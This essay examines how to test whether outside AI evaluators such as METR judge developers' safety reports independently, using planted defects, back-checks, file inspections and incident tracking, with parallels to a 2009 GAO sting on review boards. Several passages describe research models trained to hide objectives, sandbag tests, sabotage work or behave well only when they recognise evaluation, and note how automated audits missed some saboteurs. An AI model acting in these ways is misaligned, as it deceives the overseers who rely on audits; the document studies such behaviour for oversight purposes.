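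In May 2026, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. In the sabotage reviews, METR had criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey, and it now recommended a larger one with more detailed answers. Repeating that criticism doesn't suggest that the review was routine, since the weakness was still there.

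This review comes closest to a direct statement of what independent judgement requires. METR told readers which evidence its conclusion depended on and what it would probably have concluded without that evidence.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to trigger concern before the risk becomes high, so METR could accept that the risk was low and still disagree about something important.

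METR based the review on a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. If he is right, the evidence changed the evaluators' minds, which is a better sign of independent judgement than a long-standing disagreement with the company would be.

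However, an alarming result isn't necessarily adverse to the company. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for the industry to slow down, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The finding about the threshold is a better test of whether METR is willing to contradict Anthropic, because it concerns whether the company applied its own rule correctly.

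Readers can check little of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

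McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster, increasing the danger that METR was worried about. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it would apply to almost any detailed finding on this subject. Other evaluators with access to the same evidence could do some of the checking that the public can't.

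These redactions don't show how the third tier will work in practice. McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November reports, but its agreement with the embedded team limits redactions to narrow categories. A useful early test of that agreement will be whether METR's first embedded report contains more of its evidence.

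### METR's reports on OpenAI

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Nine cover at least one OpenAI model, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR produced all nine in partnership with the developer. It wrote three others, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. If METR described similar weaknesses in its evidence more bluntly in those three reports, where it had no access to lose, readers would have reason to suspect that access was influencing its partnership reports.

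The nine reports are less uniform as a series than the reviews of Anthropic. They mostly measure what a model can do, so there is often no company conclusion for METR to accept or reject. OpenAI also chooses what to include in its system cards. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that it reports outside evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant". Readers should compare the system card with the evaluator's own report to see which findings the developer chose to leave out.

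METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, is a good example of a signer declining to give a simple result. METR is best known for estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR gave three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust. Journalists and investors would have preferred one number, and METR could have supplied it by choosing one method and putting the other results in an appendix.

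An evaluator can also refuse to choose in order to avoid responsibility, as critics suspected when several auditors of online platforms declined to give an opinion. METR's case is different because it published the conflicting estimates, so readers could see how much the answer varied. A signer who called every unfavourable result uncertain and every favourable one robust would be more worrying. Readers might be able to detect that pattern across nine reports about the same developer, but not from a single report.

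Apollo Research also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Scheming research* lists an entry dated 9 July 2026 on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with its pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models. Reports by two signers on the same model are valuable, but they can confirm each other only where they address the same question. METR's time horizons and Apollo's deception tests could both be accurate and still support different conclusions about the model.

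### Real and token disagreement

Some of METR's objections are so minor that a routine approver could easily include them. In February 2026, it suggested that Anthropic attribute one redaction to "public safety and operational security reasons" instead of just "public safety reasons". The correction may be right, but it wouldn't change anyone's view of the model's safety.

METR's objection about evaluation awareness matters much more. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. If that happened in Anthropic's alignment assessment, good results would be weak evidence about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic considered eight ways that sabotage might happen. METR noted that Anthropic ruled out three of them less convincingly because its argument relied on this assessment.

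To judge whether a disagreement is token, a reader can ask how much the main conclusion would change if the signer were right. Suppose a company estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%. The signer thinks there is a 25% chance that the company's tests are misleading, in which case the risk would be 2%. Her estimate is then

(75% × 0.1%) + (25% × 2%) = 0.575%

That is almost six times the company's figure. Twenty objections to the layout would leave the estimate at 0.1%. (These numbers are invented; METR's reviews don't give such probabilities.)

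The example also shows that verbal conclusions can hide differences, since some people would call both 0.1% and 0.575% "very low". METR used Anthropic's own phrase, "very low but not negligible", for its conclusion on Opus 4.6, so a reader can't tell how far apart their estimates were. In 2025 METR had advised Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out differently. Evaluators should do the same in their own reports and ideally give a range of probabilities.

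METR's disagreements do better on this test in some reviews than in others. In 2025 its main objection only slightly reduced its confidence. In early 2026 it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By May, it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. In November it questioned whether the company had correctly applied its own threshold.

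METR agreed in all five reviews that the risk was low or very low. This is weaker evidence of leniency than five separate approvals would be, because three of the reviews concern Opus 4.6 and all five concern one developer. A careful evaluator should also have agreed if the risks really were low. METR found problems, got answers and changed its assessments, which makes the simplest form of routine approval very unlikely. The reviews can't establish whether METR's threshold for rejecting a company's main conclusion is too high.

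### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report describe who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, the access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review or challenge the work. They examined existing reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and type of access to the model. Without this context, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator who found no problem looked thoroughly or was only allowed a brief look.

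*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says that disclosure practices differ partly because developers, outside evaluators, governments and researchers play different roles. It argues for principles that would apply to all of them and make their results easier to compare.

METR's sabotage reviews do well on several of the six points. They describe the material Anthropic shared, the dates of the exchanges, the terms of publication and the limits of the evidence. But they don't name the reviewers or give the hours they spent, so readers can't check the reviewers' experience or personal interests, or judge whether they had enough time.

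Even a complete audit card would leave out some of what a reader most needs to know, such as an objection that a reviewer thought of but decided not to write down, or a project that the developer refused to start. METR's long lists of disagreements show that its reviewers noticed many weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments, but not what share of the serious ones they found, because nobody has an independent list of all the weaknesses.

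## How can a signer's judgement be tested directly?

A tester can hide a known flaw in a case and see whether the signer reports it. A second assessor can repeat the signer's work, an inspector can read the file behind the report, and anyone can wait and see whether an approved system causes harm. Of these methods, planting a flaw best matches the definition of independent judgement, because the tester changes the facts and can see whether the conclusion changes too.

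### The 2009 test of ethics boards

In the United States, many medical experiments on people need approval from an institutional review board, which checks that the risks to participants are reasonable. Some of these boards are private companies. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent a made-up study to three of these companies.

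The study was supposed to test a gel that would go into a woman's abdomen after surgery. GAO invented the manufacturer, forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, and mentioned animal tests that never took place. Two boards raised so many detailed questions that the investigators couldn't answer them and withdrew. One wanted to see the animal test results, and a member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved it unanimously after asking for simpler language in the patients' consent form.

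*Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of a March 2009 hearing, identifies the approving board as Coast IRB. According to records that Coast gave Congress, it had approved all 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, with one dissent among 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count, saying that Coast had approved more studies than that and that its later audits had overturned some approvals.

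A run of 356 approvals can have innocent explanations, such as good proposals or corrections before the vote. The fictitious study ruled out those explanations, but only for one case. The strict signer in the earlier examples misses 20% of defects, so a reader who saw a 5% chance of routine approval should raise it to about 21% after a single miss. If the flaw was so obvious that a strict signer would miss it only 5% of the time, the chance should rise to 51%.

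Coast's staff could apparently have caught the fake. When Congress asked about the study five months after the approval, the staff took only four or five hours to work out that it was a sham.

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. The two that judged the science well would have failed a test of whether they check who the researchers are. A planted defect measures how well a signer notices that kind of defect, and the result may not apply to other kinds.

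GAO used the same method in 2010 on Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products. GAO submitted 20 bogus products and obtained certification for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme rejected two and didn't respond about the other three. It relied mostly on manufacturers' own statements, so in many cases there may have been no judgement to test. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme then began revising its certification process.

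A tester could invent a company and apply in its name to a firm that issues bias audits or security certificates for AI products. An invented company could not pass as a leading AI developer, so testing the evaluators of the most advanced models requires a real developer's help. The developer could alter a model or a set of test records, and would have to withdraw the resulting report afterwards.

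### Hidden flaws in AI models

Researchers already run auditing games, in which they train a model to have a secret flaw and ask auditors to find it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to earn high scores in training without doing what the model's developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Such a game is hard to repeat because the teams can't play again once they know the answer.

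Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that an AI agent can take repeatedly. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best additional tool.

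The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had created the flaw. Averaged across the tools, it found 51% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Sometimes it misread the evidence it had. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent saw summaries describing this but mistook it for flattery.

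All 56 models are defective, so this test can't measure false alarms, which can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read a model's answers and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the model had no planted quirk, the auditor correctly said so only about half the time under two sets of instructions to the model. Under a third set, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor was right 8% of the time and usually reported a made-up goal of maximising user engagement.

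Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mixed sound models with ones that hid their abilities during tests. The people who prepared the models gave some of the sound ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. In the first phase of the main game, the auditors flagged every sound model and missed one of the defective ones. The researchers warn that the game was too small to estimate detection rates. It still shows why a tester should include sound cases, because the auditors would have looked much better if all the models had been defective.

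In another game, Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two that were not saboteurs. A researcher who does similar work in the real audits had two hours and classified all five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result 3% of the time.

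The automated part of the audit did worse, flagging only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and scores. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. A signer who read only the summary would have approved those two saboteurs.

The researcher's success is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Anthropic also built the models, ran the game and supplied the auditor. Redwood Research wrote in a post about such assessments that it was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned leading model about a year later.

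In all these games, the auditors knew that somebody might have hidden a flaw. Signers doing ordinary work don't expect one in most cases. Like the radiologists described earlier, they will probably miss more flaws in daily work than in a test.

### How many planted defects are enough?

If a signer misses all ten planted defects, we can be 95% confident that its hit rate is below about 26%. A signer with a hit rate of 26% or higher would miss all ten no more than 5% of the time (0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05).

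Success is harder to interpret. If she finds eight of the ten defects, the 95% range for her hit rate is 44% to 97%. A signer with a 44% hit rate would find eight or more only 2.5% of the time, and a signer with a 97% hit rate would find eight or fewer about as rarely. The range includes both the strict signer (80%) and the lenient one (50%), so a ten-defect test can expose a routine approver but can't tell these two apart. Finding 40 out of 50 would narrow the range to 66% to 90%.

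The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which an AI agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of possible flaws, the agent's true hit rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

Few signers write enough reports for a precise test. If 5% of a signer's cases are planted, it takes 200 reports to collect ten planted cases. It takes less work to hide altered transcripts among the hundreds she reads for each report, and this gives many more trials. However, it tests only whether she notices a bad transcript, and she could notice it and still leave it out of her conclusion.

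A tester can learn more from planted flaws by varying their severity. Suppose a signer finds none of five subtle flaws, three of five moderate ones and all five glaring ones. Her overall score is poor, but her conclusions clearly depend on the evidence. A routine approver would miss the glaring flaws as well.

### Back-checks and double assignment

In a back-check, a second assessor examines a case the signer has already reported on, so nobody has to invent a flaw. Engineering colleges did this with pollution readings in Gujarat. In double assignment, two signers examine the same case at the same time. Neither should see the other's conclusion before reaching their own, because they might adopt it.

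Simple agreement is a poor measure of their judgement. Suppose two careful signers assess the same 40 systems. They both object to 4 and both approve 32. Each also objects to 2 that the other approves. They agree on 36 out of 40, or 90%. But each of them approves 85% of systems, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. The expected agreement by chance is

(15% × 15%) + (85% × 85%) = 74.5%

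A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Pair of signers | Both object | Both approve | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 32 | 4 | 90% | 0.61 |
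| Routine, each objecting to one system at random | 0 | 38 | 2 | 95% | −0.03 |
| Routine, never objecting | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

Two signers who approve everything agree perfectly. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't help, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. Double assignment can therefore make a pair of routine approvers look reliable unless the cases include some defective systems.

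Kappa also falls when defects are rare, even if the signers are just as good, so a low kappa in a market with very few bad systems is not a sign of carelessness. Two strict signers whose mistakes are independent would have a kappa of about 0.46 if 10% of systems were defective, but only 0.10 if 1% were.

A high kappa can mislead too, because two assessors can miss the same things. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), two AI models that read other models' answers agreed with a kappa of 0.822. The paper warns against interpreting this as agreement with people. Evaluators increasingly use AI models to read transcripts, so a back-check with the same model, or a similar one, may only repeat the first mistake.

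The nearest thing to double assignment for advanced models so far was unplanned. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, then tested four models, including Opus 4.1, for sabotage of safety research in tasks simulating work at an AI laboratory. But METR mostly assessed Anthropic's argument, while UK AISI ran new tests, so a kappa for the two would mean little.

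A second review can find what the first one missed. METR (2026) noted minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had not caught, though this wasn't a blind back-check because METR had read Anthropic's report.

Back-checking a sample can easily miss the bad reports. Suppose 4 of a signer's 40 reports are seriously wrong and an inspector re-examines 8 at random. The sample has about a 61% chance of including at least one of the bad reports. If the inspector recognises only 80% of the bad reports in the sample, the chance of catching any falls to 51%. Even an inspector who recognises every bad report would have to re-examine 21 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of catching one. As with the second screening of cervical smears, checking a small share works better as a way to discourage carelessness than as a way to correct every mistake.

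The second assessor also needs the version of the model that the signer saw. Developers change their models often, so in a back-check three months later the assessor may find a new flaw or miss one that the developer has since fixed. The developer should therefore keep a copy of each assessed model.

### Inspecting the work file

A signer's file can show how she reached a conclusion even when nobody knows whether it was right. An inspector should look for signs that the evidence could still have changed her mind.

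| What to examine | What suggests routine approval | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the evidence and the conclusion | She wrote the conclusion before the main results arrived and never revised it | She may draft an expected conclusion early, and dates can be false |
| Who proposed each test | She ran only tests that the company suggested | The company's tests may be good, and her own may be trivial |
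| Changes between drafts | No finding or statement of confidence ever changed | A sound system may give her no reason to change anything |
| Who overruled whom | She dismissed a colleague's objection without citing evidence | The colleague may have been wrong, or staff may have stopped recording objections |

Most recorded disputes will begin with a tester who has found a problem, so most of the signer's overrulings will favour the company. The inspector should also count the objections the signer upheld. A signer who overruled 12 objections and upheld 10 has a very different record from one who overruled 12 and upheld none.

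Coast's file reveals much more than its vote does. GAO had falsely told Coast that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel for sale, which might explain why Coast approved a study that the others turned down. But the transcript from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce includes the subcommittee chairman's account of Coast's emails and interviews. According to him, one of the board's doctors had asked whether the FDA claim was true, and nobody followed up. The doctor told the other members that a lack of FDA approval wouldn't change his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted for the study without reading all of it.

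The doctor's email comes close to an admission of routine approval, at least about that piece of evidence. He wrote that his conclusion would be the same even if that evidence were false. He may have had a medical reason, since Dueber said the doctor performed this kind of surgery with a similar product. But the board had no data on the gel itself, because none existed.

The US audit regulator inspects financial auditors' files this way, and accountants also review one another's work. Both methods find bad work but don't always stop it. BF Borgers, for example, kept growing despite poor inspection results.

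Peer reviewers can also miss bad work. The accounting profession has warned that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, which suggests that ordinary reviews had been missing copied audits. The number of deficiencies inspectors find can't show whether inspections improve later work, because if inspectors choose audits that look risky, the number may stay high even as auditors in general improve. A fairer test would be to inspect firms chosen at random, then plant the same defects at inspected and uninspected firms and compare how many each group catches.

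METR has examined an AI developer in a similar way. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) received a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that were missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. To test METR, an inspector would need equivalent material from METR, including its early drafts and its staff's disagreements.

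### What happened after the favourable report?

Outcomes can reveal a miss that nobody planted or checked for. Counting every incident against the signer would be unfair, though. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and criminals later use it for fraud. Her report never covered fraud. If the model does help someone with a biological weapon, the reader should ask three questions:

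- Did the incident involve the version that she assessed, with the same safeguards?
- Did the flaw exist when she signed?
- Should an assessment with her stated access and level of assurance have found it?

If all three answers are yes, the incident counts as a miss. For this comparison, the report has to state its scope and the model's version precisely. A signer who writes only that a model is "safe for its intended use" is hard to prove wrong.

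A lack of incidents is weak evidence of good judgement. In the earlier example, 2.3% of the systems that the strict signer approves are defective, compared with 10% for the routine approver. Suppose a quarter of those defective systems cause a known incident within a year. After 40 favourable reports, the strict signer has about an 80% chance of a year without incidents, but the routine approver still has a 36% chance.

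Coast defended itself in a press release, published in Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, by saying that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. That would matter if Coast had reliable ways of hearing about harm. Sponsors had to report serious problems, but Dueber told Congress that if a trial had gone smoothly, Coast wouldn't have known whether any patient had received the gel until it reviewed the study six months later. AI evaluators may know even less about what happens to the models they approve.

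Comparing signers by incidents is also difficult, because a popular model has more chances to cause harm than an obscure one. A reader could count incidents per million users, but some developers look harder for incidents than others, and not all of them disclose what they find. For the worst dangers, waiting for incidents also defeats the purpose of the assessment.

### Cost, secrecy and recognisable tests

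Repeating the whole assessment for 8 of 40 reports would cost between $2.4 million and $4.8 million, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. The second assessor can save most of this by repeating only the test that matters most to each report's conclusion. This checks less of the signer's work, but it can still expose a made-up result.

Developers may object to letting another outsider see their secrets. An inspector can read the file at the developer's office and publish only the result, such as "three of ten planted defects found". The public then has to trust the inspector, but it learns much more than it would from the signer's word alone.

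Some signers will also complain that secret tests are unfair. Coast called GAO's investigation illegal and said that Congress had singled it out without evidence of a crime. Dueber asked why GAO had tested three boards instead of 40 or 50. His objection is fair for boards in general, since GAO deliberately picked three whose paperwork looked light, and one approval in three is no estimate of how often review boards approve bad studies. But it is a poor defence of Coast, because the other two boards passed the test. A contract could meet the complaint about secrecy by telling signers that they will be tested, but not when.

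A test can have serious consequences for the signer. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports that the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five "serious violations" and that Coast then announced it would close. One miss is a good reason for a regulator to inspect a signer's files, but it normally shouldn't lead the regulator to shut her down, since even a strict signer would miss one defect in five.

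Signers who recognise a test can behave well during it and then return to routine approval. GAO's investigators gave their characters names such as April Phuls and put the company in Chetesville, Arizona, which gave Coast clues that the submission was fake. A more careful tester would base planted cases on flaws from real ones and mix them at random into ordinary work. Some signers may still guess that they are being tested. It helps if they respond by treating every odd case as a possible test, as long as they don't start raising false alarms about everything.

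### Who checks the checker?

Brundage and colleagues propose that governments create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit modelled on the US audit regulator. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good the audits are, and to publish the results.

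Unlike individual readers, this body could keep a secret stock of altered models and records, assign back-checks, read work files and compare many signers on the same cases. By pooling planted cases across a firm, it could collect 50 trials much sooner than anyone testing a single signer. It could also track incidents after every favourable report.

But a supervisor can also approve by routine. In its 2009 investigation, GAO invented a review board and registered it with the US health department. According to the hearing transcript, the board's president was a three-legged dog. Kutz reports that the department received around 300 registrations and 300 related applications from research organisations every month, and that three employees handled them all. Even if they did nothing else, they had less than an hour for each submission. Officials said that they didn't check whether the information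 was true, and that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff.

A body that audits AI auditors would also have to hire from the small group of people it supervises. Former evaluators would understand the work, but they might go easy on old colleagues or hope to rejoin them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and the supervising body could adopt a similar rule for its staff.

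Planted defects are a better check on the supervisor than adding another supervisor above it, who would need checking too. The correct answers don't depend on the supervisor's judgement, so if the body publishes each planted defect and the signer's report after the test, outsiders can score the result themselves. They can also test the body by sending its inspectors a work file in which the conclusion is dated before the evidence and seeing whether anyone objects.
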